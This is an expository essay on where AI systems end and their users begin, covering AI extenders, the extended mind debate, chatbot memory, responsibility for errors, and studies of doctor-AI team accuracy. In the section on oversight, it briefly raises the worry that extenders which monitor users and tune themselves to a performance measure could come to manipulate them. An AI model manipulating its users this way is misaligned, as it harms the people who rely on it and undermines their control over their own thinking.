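# The blurred boundary between human and AI cognition

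## Why it can be hard to say where an AI system ends

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write, translate and diagnose. Many AI systems also depend on people to label data, check outputs or take over when the software gets stuck. When a person and a program work together this closely, it can be hard to say which of them did what, or where the AI system ends and its user begins. What a safety engineer should test and whom a court should hold liable both depend on what counts as the system.

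Take a person who knows some Spanish and has to turn Spanish letters into English with the help of translation software. She could paste in a whole letter and send on whatever comes out. Or she could work through it with the software sentence by sentence, leaving the easy sentences to the program, keeping the difficult ones for herself, and correcting the output where it makes no sense. After a few weeks she knows where the program tends to fail. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), use interactive translation as their example, and they expect this second way of working to give much better results than the person or the software could reach alone. (They offer it as an illustration and report no experiment.) Writing A for the person and E for the software, they distinguish four arrangements:

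| Notation | Arrangement | In translation | If the software disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A←E | The AI replaces the person | The program translates whole texts and nobody intervenes | The work stops until someone else does it |
| A+E | The AI works beside the person | Each does a share, and the person thinks as she did before | The person carries on with her share |
| A[E] | The AI extends the person | She works through the program and has reorganised her own method around it | She loses the whole gain, and perhaps more |
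| AE | The AI has taught the person | She has picked up the program's good solutions and uses them unaided | Little changes |

A person could use the same program in all four arrangements, so the product's name is not enough to identify which one she is in.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use the word *extender* only for the E in A[E]. They define a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual element outside the person that, when coupled with the person, enables, aids, enhances or improves cognition. The definition also requires that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when the element is absent. An AI extender is one that runs on AI.

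To illustrate the removal criterion, suppose the translator scored 60 out of 100 for accuracy before she ever used the software, and scores 85 with it. If she loses access and scores 60 again, she has lost the whole benefit. If she scores 52, she is worse than before she started using it, probably because she no longer practises the sentences she used to hand over. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this atrophy. A score of 75 would mean that she had learned something from the software and kept it, which moves her some way towards AE. Hernández-Orallo and Vold locate the safety problem in A[∅], the person without her extender, because A[E], the person with it, may perform very well until the service fails. They therefore want certifiers to look above all at what happens when an extender changes or stops.

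Losing a benefit when a tool is removed is not enough to make the tool an extender, though. A tourist who pastes a menu into the same program also loses the whole benefit without it, but Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call that outsourcing because it doesn't meet their requirement of coupling. They set no threshold for how much coupling is enough, and they concede that the lines are sometimes blurry.

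Hernández-Orallo and Vold also require E to lack autonomy, because an autonomous E would be a collaborator. This condition is harder to apply now that much AI takes the form of agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps its records. The harness can loop through reasoning, acting and observing with no human intervention. Someone may talk a problem through with an agent and leave it to work alone an hour later, which would make the same system first an extender and then a collaborator.

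The definition does not require A to be human. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that A could be an AI system and E a person, as in human computation, where a program organises a computation and people carry out some of its steps.

### Social coupling in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's work studies a single agent that perceives, chooses and acts, with people outside it as designers or overseers. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) takes a wider view and lists dozens of properties of AI systems that might matter for safety. One of them, under "types of integration", is *social coupling*.

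According to the survey, it is sometimes "hard to determine where a system starts and ends" because the system interacts with people and other systems. The survey describes a blurred boundary between human cognition and the AI that assists, extends or supports it. It describes another between computation inside an AI system and computation done in the environment or by other agents, such as human computation.

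The survey's entry on social coupling mentions no concrete effect, unlike the neighbouring entries, which note that a system that needs live location data may fail without it and that a swarm of robots may be robust but hard to control. The survey's conclusion does not return to social coupling either. The entry is a remark in a long list, which the survey presents as a first step, so it would be a mistake to read a theory into it.

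An example elsewhere in the survey gives some idea of why this matters. A diagnosis assistant designed to receive no feedback once it is in use may still receive some through the kinds of cases doctors bring to it, how often they bring them, and how they phrase their questions. A safety analysis that treats the assistant as isolated from the doctors who use it would miss this feedback.

The following year a largely overlapping group, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, sorted AI systems into ten kinds in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020). These included the agent, the estimator (such as a face recogniser) and the extender (such as a memory assistant for people with dementia). They counted how often each kind appeared in about 111,000 documents from an archive of AI research and news. Five kinds made up about 90% of the mentions in recent research, and the extender was not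 one of them. Among papers that touched on safety, agents were linked to by far the widest range of issues. The keyword search would have missed papers that described tightly coupled tools in other terms, but the gap is large.

The same paper classifies self-driving cars in two ways. Its table lists them as agents, but its discussion attributes some accidents to people mistaking the cars for agents when the cars of the time were extenders, not yet fit to drive without a person. Both descriptions can be right, because whether a car is an agent or an extender depends on what the person in it has to do.

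Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go much further than the 2019 entry and argue that nobody can make AI safe by constraining the AI alone. They think alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, should treat the person and the AI together as its unit. Their position paper argues from existing literature and includes no new experiment.

### Boundaries, causes and responsibility

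A *system boundary* separates the parts someone counts as a system from their surroundings. Where to draw it depends on what one wants to know. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Language models failed to coordinate at the game until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. Whether "the AI" could play Hanabi therefore depends on whether the term covers only the model or also the added steps. If a person chooses the moves when the program's confidence is low, the system playing the game includes that person too.

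*Coupling* is continuous two-way influence between two parts. A program that learns a translator's preferences changes along with her, whereas a printed dictionary influences her but stays the same. Coupling comes in degrees and probably has more than one dimension. *Cognition spaces* (2026) places pairs of humans and AI systems along three axes: how complex the AI is, how much control the person has through feedback, and how rich and lasting their exchange is. Gutoreva and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's over repeated use, which is how much the AI's decisions help predict the person's. A high value would not prove coupling, since two competent translators who have never met will also agree on most sentences. Their other suggestion, checking how far a person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions,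 seems more promising.

A tool may be tightly coupled to someone's thinking and still only be a cause of it. Coffee helps a translator concentrate, but it isn't part of the translating. The paper on which a mathematician works through an equation is a harder case, because some of the steps seem to happen on the page. Philosophers use the word *constitution* for being part of a process as opposed to merely influencing it. The extended mind thesis, the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, depends on this distinction. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) makes the claim for AI systems that adapt to their users as the users adapt to them, do the same job as a mental function, and have the right causal links to the person. According to that paper, a critic must either name what such a system still lacks or give up functionalism, the view that a state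 is mental because of the job it does.

Some recent papers don't try to settle whether an AI system is part of its user's mind or only a support for it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system someone reasons with needs a justification even if the system is only a support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) focuses instead on how working with an AI affects what a person can do without it, and on what the two achieve together. Researchers can study both of these questions by observation, whichever side of the philosophical dispute is right.

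*Responsibility* has at least three senses, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. Suppose a pharmacy wants a Spanish version of an English label that reads "once a day". The software leaves "once" untranslated, the translator does not notice, and a patient reads it as the Spanish word for eleven. Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the result, including the software, the translator's oversight and the pharmacy's decision to print. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. It usually requires that a person knew or should have known what was happening and could have acted differently, so a translator who had an afternoon to check one label deserves more blame than one whose employer gave her three hundred to check in the same time. Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns. In many places, a business may have to compensate the patient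 for an employee's mistake even if its owner did nothing blameworthy.

### Machines that help and machines that replace

Computers were once people, employed by observatories, and later by armies and aircraft laboratories, to calculate by hand. Organisers split long calculations into steps so simple that most of the staff did not need to understand the whole. Electronic machines took over those steps in the middle of the twentieth century, leaving open what people should do alongside them. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that machines do this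 clerical work in close partnership with people, who would set the goals and judge the results. Licklider expected the two contributions to blend so thoroughly in many operations that it would be "difficult to separate them neatly in analysis". If the person and the machine both find relevant precedents, and the machine then suggests what the person was already inclined to do, it is not obvious whose decision it was. He contrasted this partnership with "humanly extended machines", whose designers had aimed for full automation and kept operators only for the functions they could not automate.

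In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) drew the boundary around a trained person together with their language, artefacts and methods, and credited any increase in intelligence to this whole. He imagined an architect working with a computer "clerk" that works out, among much else, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. To show how much thinking depends on tools, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it got larger when he hurried. He then asked what would have become of record-keeping and careful written argument in a civilisation that had only such pencils. The experiment shows at most that a worse tool makes writing worse, and the rest is conjecture, but degrading one part to see what happens to the whole is close to the removal criterion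 of 2019.

The rival aim was a machine that needs no human partner. Hernández-Orallo and Vold trace it to Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a person. Under that aim, any person still in the system is there because the AI is not yet good enough or because someone has to supervise it. Licklider accepted that machines would think alone in the distant future and proposed symbiosis for the interim. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

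### Three questions to ask of each case

No general rule fixes the boundary, so it helps to ask three narrower questions about any given arrangement: what stops working when one part is removed, who can correct or stop the whole, and who is responsible for the outcome.

Removing either the software or the translator makes the work worse. The translator's score falls to 60 or lower without the software. The program still produces text without the translator, but nobody catches the label that tells a patient to take eleven pills. This is evidence of dependence, but dependence alone doesn't make something a part. The software also stops in a power cut, and nobody counts the power station as part of the translator.

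The 2019 survey covers a familiar topic in AI safety, whether an operator can halt a system, modify it or update its goals. This naturally suggests an operator outside the system, but in A[E] the operator is also one of the parts. She can overrule any sentence, but she has formed her sense of when to do so while working with the program. The company that runs the program may be able to alter it overnight without asking her. Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry in particular that extenders that monitor their users and adjust themselves to improve some measure of performance could come to manipulate those users.

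Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask how responsibility for a mistake differs between a doctor who uses a diagnosis system and a diagnosis system that works alone. They leave the question open, but note that software licences commonly make the user responsible and that makers of AI extenders could do the same. They also point out that where the law forbids an autonomous system, or demands a human in the loop (a person whose action or approval is a required step), a company has an incentive to hire people and extend them with the same software it may not run alone. A doctor's signature would satisfy the rule even if the doctor only passed on the program's answer.

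## A notebook and a chatbot: can AI be part of a person's mind?

If a translation program is part of the translator's mind, its mistakes might seem to be her mistakes. Philosophers asked whether a tool can be part of someone's thinking long before chatbots existed. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) started with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, before deciding where to put it. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If using the implant counts as thinking, they asked, why doesn't using the button?

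Their answer, known as the parity principle, is that anything in the outside world that does a job we would readily call part of thinking if it happened inside the head is part of the thinking. Anyone who objects that it happens outside the skull is assuming the point in dispute. Clark and Chalmers don't claim that consciousness spreads into the button. Much of what the brain does to retrieve a memory or form a sentence is also unconscious, and it is generally accepted as part of the mind.

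### Otto and Inga

A turn in Tetris is over in a second. Clark and Chalmers also wanted to show that beliefs, which can last for years, may lie partly outside the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She already believed this before she recalled the address, just as people keep most of their beliefs while thinking about something else. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, where he writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that the notebook contained part of that belief.

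Clark and Chalmers think it adds a needless step to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. He uses the notebook for almost everything, so almost every explanation of what he does would need that step, and nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. They conclude that the difference between the two men's beliefs lies in the notebooks.

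Clark and Chalmers regard the other differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga could also lose the address if a surgeon tampered with her brain, or even after a few drinks. Otto has to look at a page to retrieve the address, but the Terminator in the Arnold Schwarzenegger film also sees his memories displayed in front of him, and they argue that these are still memories.

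Clark and Chalmers thought that only some handy sources of information are part of the mind. They picked out four features of Otto's notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there. They were sure that the first three features matter but doubted whether the fourth does, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously endorsing them, for instance through subliminal perception. According to a footnote, the two men's names appear in order of how strongly they believed the overall idea.

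### The four conditions and a chatbot with memory

Some chatbots keep notes on their users and draw on them in later conversations. Suppose the translator tells her chatbot that one client wants British spelling, and it stores a note. It also infers from her corrections that she likes informal phrasing, and stores that without telling her. When she asks what a Spanish legal term means, it composes an answer on the spot. The four conditions give different results for these three pieces of information.

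| Condition | Spelling note she dictated | Style note the chatbot inferred | Answer about the legal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rarely acts without it | Met if she does nearly all her work through the chatbot | Met in the same case, though she doesn't know it | Met only if she always asks |
| Easy access | Mostly met | Doubtful, since she may not know the note exists | Mostly met |
| Automatic endorsement | Met, and reasonably so | Met only in the sense that she goes along with the results | Met by trusting users, often unwisely |
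| Endorsed in the past | Met | Not met | Not met |

The dictated note does nearly as well as Otto's notebook. Its main weakness is that software selects which notes the chatbot uses for a given request, whereas Otto finds the page himself. If the software skips the spelling note, the draft comes back in American spelling and she may not notice.

The inferred note is a stranger case because it affects her work every day although she has never read it, and she might reject it if she did. Someone who drops the fourth condition, as Clark and Chalmers were somewhat inclined to do, could compare the note to an attitude she has picked up without noticing. The comparison is imperfect because a company decided what kinds of things the program should infer about her and keep.

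In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of the conditions for being part of a person's mind, unless that person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description fits far more people now. They would not rule out a chatbot because it talks back, since they allowed that one member of a very interdependent couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's concept of an AI extender is narrower on this point, because it excludes anything that acts autonomously.

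### Part of the mind, or only a cause?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that all this shows only how closely Otto and his notebook are coupled. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to the muscle, yet they are not part of it. Otto may always carry his notebook, use it and trust it, but Adams and Aizawa say this doesn't make the notebook part of his mind. They call the inference from coupling to being part of the mind the coupling-constitution fallacy. Piredda (2017) sets out their objection in order to answer it in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

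Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, and they propose two criteria. First, a cognitive process involves representations whose meaning doesn't come from anyone's interpretation. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people read it that way, whereas Inga's memory, on their view, has its meaning without being interpreted. Second, cognitive processes run on particular mechanisms of the kind psychologists study. Human short-term memory, for example, holds about five to seven letters. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain, but they deny that any actual mind does.

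Clark replies to the first mark that a cognitive process can include representations with underived meaning without consisting entirely of them. He never proposed to build a thinker entirely out of notebooks, and Otto's brain still carries out much of the process. Adams and Aizawa concede that they don't know how much of a cognitive process must have underived meaning, and Piredda argues that, given this concession, the first mark doesn't count against Otto. Against the second mark, she points out that an animal whose memory had a different capacity would still have a memory. As for the alleged fallacy, she recommends that defenders of the extended mind accept the inference. She thinks that, given some minimal idea of what cognition is, we ought to use coupling to decide where a cognitive system ends. This clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone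 who doubted from the start that coupling can make one thing part of another.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that thinking depends on tools and surroundings far more than people used to suppose, but he says that it still takes place inside the person. He calls this the hypothesis of embedded cognition. Suppose a man wants to talk to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He doesn't need to compare what he sees with a detailed mental image of her. He can look for anything that moves and start talking. The nearly empty room has made his task easier without becoming part of his mind. Rupert argues that psychologists should prefer his view unless the extended view explains something that his cannot, because his requires fewer changes to what they already believe.

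He also rejects the argument that the tools must be part of the thinking because we have to study them to understand it. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Rupert's most awkward example for Clark and Chalmers is directory assistance. Otto can ring it whenever he needs a number, it is easy to reach, and he believes what the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already believes the telephone number of every listed person in the country, which Rupert thinks is absurd. The fourth condition would rule this out, since Otto has never consciously endorsed those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside Otto. If it determines which outside things count as his beliefs, the inner part of the system has a special status, which the extended view was supposed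 to deny.

A common worry is that everything online will turn out to be part of everyone's mind. Chatbots make this worry worse because they answer questions about almost anything, while directory assistance supplies only telephone numbers. Without the fourth condition, a person who always asked her chatbot and always trusted it would already believe whatever it was going to tell her about organic chemistry. It is unclear what that belief would be, because the chatbot has not yet composed the answer and might give a different one tomorrow.

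Clark and Chalmers can reply that the conditions come in degrees and that intermediate cases may have no definite answer. But I think they have a better reply in their own paper, where the argument from Tetris is about processes and the argument from Otto is about beliefs.

Rupert's directory example is a problem only for the claim about beliefs. Someone could deny that the translator believes anything about a legal term before she asks the chatbot, and still hold that when she spends ten minutes working out its meaning through questions and corrections, the thinking takes place partly in the software.

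### Tools that do what brains cannot

Otto's notebook is a good example because it does roughly what memory does, but most useful tools are less like anything in the brain. Paper helps with 777 × 999 because it holds the intermediate results while the person works on the next digit, which brains do badly. Later defenders of the extended mind, often called the second wave, therefore stopped requiring tools to resemble parts of the mind. *Enacting Media* quotes Clark himself as saying that external structures work by coming to "complement our individual cognitive profiles". On this view, it hardly matters that a notebook lacks the limits of human short-term memory, since people use notebooks to get round those limits.

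The change helps the case for chatbots, which differ from brains in speed, breadth and the mistakes they make. It doesn't answer Rupert, who can agree that the best tools supply what people lack and still deny that those tools are part of anyone's mind.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) writes that it is our "basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems out of biological and non-biological resources. He thinks remembering this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. He also proposes "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Ep. 14*, a podcast episode about the article, explains as new skills for reasoning with AI support. The long history of writing and calculating tools makes it less alarming that people now think with chatbots, but it is weaker evidence that the results will be good. Gutoreva and colleagues, who want to model AI as part of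 the self, nevertheless stress that older tools supported separate functions such as memory or arithmetic, while generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do.

### Consulting a chatbot and adopting its words

Cognitive hygiene presumably includes checking what a chatbot says, but Otto does not check his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects on these grounds that language models give wrong answers that sound very confident, so a sensible user will not endorse their output automatically. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". If we keep the third condition, a chatbot comes closest to being part of a person's mind when that person accepts its answers without checking them, which is the worst way to use it.

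The objection depends on how strictly one reads "automatically". Inga trusts her memory by default, but she would check it if she arrived on 53rd Street and found a car park. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who follows her navigation app without question as long as all seems well. If such default trust is enough, a chatbot could meet the condition on subjects where its user has found it reliable and has some way of noticing its mistakes. It would still fail the condition on subjects where the user has to verify every answer.

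Sometimes software supplies words while a person is still forming a thought, so she is neither trusting a stored record nor checking a finished answer. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a conversation at a conference. A speaker says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too… and cannot find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it and carries on. The speaker did hold that opinion, and he made the word his own by accepting it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI to play the colleague's part increasingly often.

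They coin the word *midtended* for cognition that falls between the intended and the extended. By their definition, midtention occurs when what a generative system contributes becomes constitutive of a person's intentional production of something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. They distinguish cases along two dimensions:

- *Depth* is how finely the contributions of person and system interlock. If they exchange whole paragraphs or pictures, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call it conversation, and they put most current use of chatbots here. Midtention begins at about the level of single words or musical notes. Deeper still would be a link to the nervous system itself.
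- *Width* is how much the system takes into account. It may have only the last word to go on, or the whole text, or at the extreme everything the person has ever written and read.

They gave ChatGPT the unfinished sentence about Deleuze, and it offered "dense and abstract for some readers", a fair description but not the word the speaker was looking for. They suggest that a system tuned to the speaker's papers and messages could have produced "abstruse", though they did not test this. Depth is also separate from ability. An agent that works independently and delivers an excellent report is at the conversational end of the scale, while a modest program that completes lines of code as a programmer types is much closer to midtention.

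The definition relies on a sense of authorship, which can be mistaken. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo concede that people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness, or because they fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. They also discuss a smart tennis racket that anticipates a player's movements and alters them in ways she is not fully aware of, even though she feels in full control. Theorists of the extended mind used to treat such seamlessness as a sign that a tool had become part of the person. When the tool has its own influence on the result, seamlessness may only mean that the person cannot tell what the tool did. What the person would have refused is a better indication. If the speaker would have rejected "beautiful" and "short", his acceptance of "abstruse" is some evidence of his opinion of Deleuze.

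### Digital Andy

A chatbot may also have something like a notebook of its own. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a system called Digital Andy to answer questions in the manner of Andy Clark, and asked whether its store of documents was part of it. They took 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, and divided them once into 7,931 paragraphs and again into 1,086 longer sections. A program converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. When someone types a question, an app converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages, and sends them with the question in a prompt to a language model, GPT-3.5. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. The model does not change, much as Otto's brain does not change when he writes in his notebook.

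Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to the system and judged the answers themselves. When they asked the plain model who Otto was, it remarked on the Germanic origins of the name. With the retrieved passages, it identified him correctly. But retrieval could fail. The system correctly answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when it searched by paragraph. When it searched by section, it did not retrieve even the fact that Clark had a cat, although the sentence about Lolo was among the stored documents both times. Otto's second condition, easy access, therefore depends on details of the software that a user never sees.

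When Smart and colleagues turned retrieval off but told the model to impersonate Clark, it could, surprisingly, still say who Otto was, presumably because its training data had included Clark's work. This seems unlike Otto, who has the address only in his notebook. Smart and colleagues concluded that the difference need not matter. A person who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still do it on paper, and the paper plays the same role as it would for someone who couldn't. The test is whether the model uses the passages it receives, and its answers suggested that it did. When asked about the Dark Room Problem, a topic in Clark's work, the impersonating model did not connect it to his theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, whereas the model with retrieval did.

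A second, more serious difference is that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model in Digital Andy only responds to what the app sends it. The app receives the question, searches the documents, calls the model and displays the reply, so one could just as well say that the model is part of the app. The paper concludes that Digital Andy probably does not count as an extended system, although this is Smart's verdict and the three authors disagreed about how much the difference matters.

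The verdict would not apply to models that can search without an explicit instruction, as Smart and colleagues mention ChatGPT can do on the web. Such a model does roughly what Otto does. Whether it has beliefs is a separate question, and for readers who doubt that it does, Smart and colleagues suggest the term "extended computation" instead of "extended cognition".

The question of who starts the process applies to people as well. A translator who turns to her chatbot when she is stuck is in Otto's position. If an assistant watches her work all day and asks her to settle the points it is unsure of, her position is more like the notebook's. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* calls this general idea human-extended machine cognition and contrasts it with Clark's view that extended thinking always has a living organism at its centre.

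### Errors, developers and withdrawal

Suppose the extended mind thesis is true and the spelling note in the chatbot is one of the translator's beliefs. If the note is wrong, she has a false belief, but that alone does not make her blameworthy. If a surgeon had tampered with Inga's memory, Inga would hold a false belief about the museum through no fault of her own. Whether the translator deserves blame still depends on what she should have known and could have done.

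Telakivi and colleagues argue that whether a device is part of someone's thinking is a separate question from whether it is part of them as a responsible agent. They take a moral agent to be someone who can choose freely, can weigh moral reasons when deciding what to do, and is motivated and able to act on the decision. They imagine devices that change whether a person meets these conditions. Riku cannot recognise other people's emotions and often upsets them without realising it. A helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices lets him take them into account, so he becomes responsible for how he treats people in situations where he used to have an excuse. Reko uses an assistant to plan his days, until his choices come from the device and he no longer controls them. Jari's memory aid feeds him vivid scenes that never happened, and he bases his moral reasoning on them. Reko and Jari become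 less responsible, at least in the parts of life that the devices affect.

Although the coupling may be equally close in all three cases, Telakivi and colleagues are inclined to include Riku's helmet in the agent and to treat the other two devices as outside forces that suppress an agent. Most people would probably agree. But if we include a device in the agent because it supports his moral capacities, then those capacities are the reason to hold him responsible, and the device's being part of him isn't an independent reason. Telakivi and colleagues also report Clowes, Smart and Heersmink's view that the main questions about responsibility, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether an AI extender is part of the mind or only acts on it.

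The thesis would give a company a poor excuse for its chatbot's errors, even if the company could call them the user's own thoughts. The maker of a faulty brain implant is still responsible for it after it has become part of the patient, and most people would expect that maker to take more care than the maker of a notebook. Telakivi and colleagues say that the designer may be responsible in some cases and the user in others, and that the user's share depends on whether she chose to use the device and knew the risks. A translator who dictated a note and never corrected it has less reason to complain than one whose chatbot inferred the note and kept it out of sight.

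Clark and Chalmers ended their paper by suggesting that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Burning Otto's notebook would then be closer to injuring him than to destroying his property. They did not settle what happens if someone secretly changes an entry and Otto trusts the new one. A chatbot's owner can interfere in similar ways with millions of people at once, by deleting their stored notes or changing how the model uses them.

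Withdrawing a tool, such as a wheelchair, can do serious harm even if it was never part of anyone's mind. The taxi driver could hardly find her way without the app, and Riku would lose a capacity that his relationships had come to depend on. Reko and Jari would probably recover if they stopped using their devices, though Telakivi and colleagues warn that Reko might find it hard to make his own choices again and that Jari's false memories might stay with him. So the thesis does not imply that a company must never change or withdraw a product. It would make the user's consent matter more, as a patient's consent matters in surgery. A company could at least let users take a readable copy of their stored notes. It is harder to see what it could give them in place of a model whose habits they have spent a year learning.

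## Doctors who work with AI: how the pair performs and what remains without it

Experiments can show whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, and what the person can still do after the AI is taken away. Medicine offers some of the best evidence on both questions, because many doctors already work with AI and a biopsy or later diagnosis often shows which answer was right. Experiments are unlikely to settle the dispute over Otto's notebook, which is about what counts as part of a mind.

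### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether the same 100 scans show cancer. Both are right about 70 scans, only the doctor is right about 10, only the AI is right about 15, and both are wrong about 5. The doctor alone would score 80 and the AI 85. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree on 75 scans, and the pair's score depends on how it settles the other 25.

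| Rule for the 25 disagreements | Settled correctly | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 10 | 80 |
| Toss a coin | 12.5 on average | 82.5 |
| Follow the AI | 15 | 85 |
| Choose correctly every time | 25 | 95 |

If an AI was more accurate than a hospital's doctors, the hospital could toss a coin to choose between each doctor's answer and the AI's, and truthfully say that AI had made its doctors more accurate. The AI alone would still be more accurate than the two combined this way.

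The pair beats the AI only if it settles more than 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly. Suppose the doctor starts from the AI's answers, which are right in 85 cases. She gains a case each time she rightly overrules the AI and loses one each time she wrongly overrules it, so more than half of her overrulings have to be right. If she overruled the AI in every disagreement, she would be right in only 10 of the 25, so she needs some way to tell those 10 cases from the other 15.

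The pair's performance also depends on whether the doctor and the AI make different mistakes. If both had been right on 80 scans, only the AI on 5 and neither on 15, their separate scores would still be 80 and 85, but even someone who always picked the better of their two answers could not score above 85.

### Pairs in experiments

People in experiments have mostly not chosen well enough when to rely on the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments that used different scales, it divided each difference in average performance by the spread of the individual scores (Hedges' g). The pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect, but worse than whichever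 of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Results varied widely around the average. When people alone did better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One research team found both patterns, using two tasks with the same set-up and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. So for every 100 hotel reviews, people overruled the AI wrongly four more times than rightly, while for every 100 birds, they overruled it rightly 17 more times than wrongly. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

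The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than their better member, by 0.27, when people had to pick from fixed options. They did better, by 0.19, when people had to produce something, such as a text or an image, though this gain could be due to chance because there were only 34 such results. The difference between the two kinds of task was too large to put down to chance. A possible reason is that someone writing a document can supply the ideas and leave the routine passages to the AI, whereas in the decision experiments the person and the AI usually each did the whole job, and then the person chose between the two answers.

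Most of those experiments used AI that only classified or predicted. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a sequel about generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. That is a serious omission, since without such a test nobody can tell whether the pair did better than the AI alone.

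The sequel differs from the earlier analysis on two points. It found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. It also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas explanations made no clear difference in the earlier analysis. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because experiments that divide the work or provide explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

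Doctors who consult a chatbot seem to fit the general pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it. This was a single trial, and its written cases were tidier than the information doctors get from patients in a surgery.

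Still, doctors are increasingly in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, choosing tests and managing cases. Newer models are considerably stronger. As the AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the doctor to catch, and when she disagrees with it, she is more likely to be the one who is wrong.

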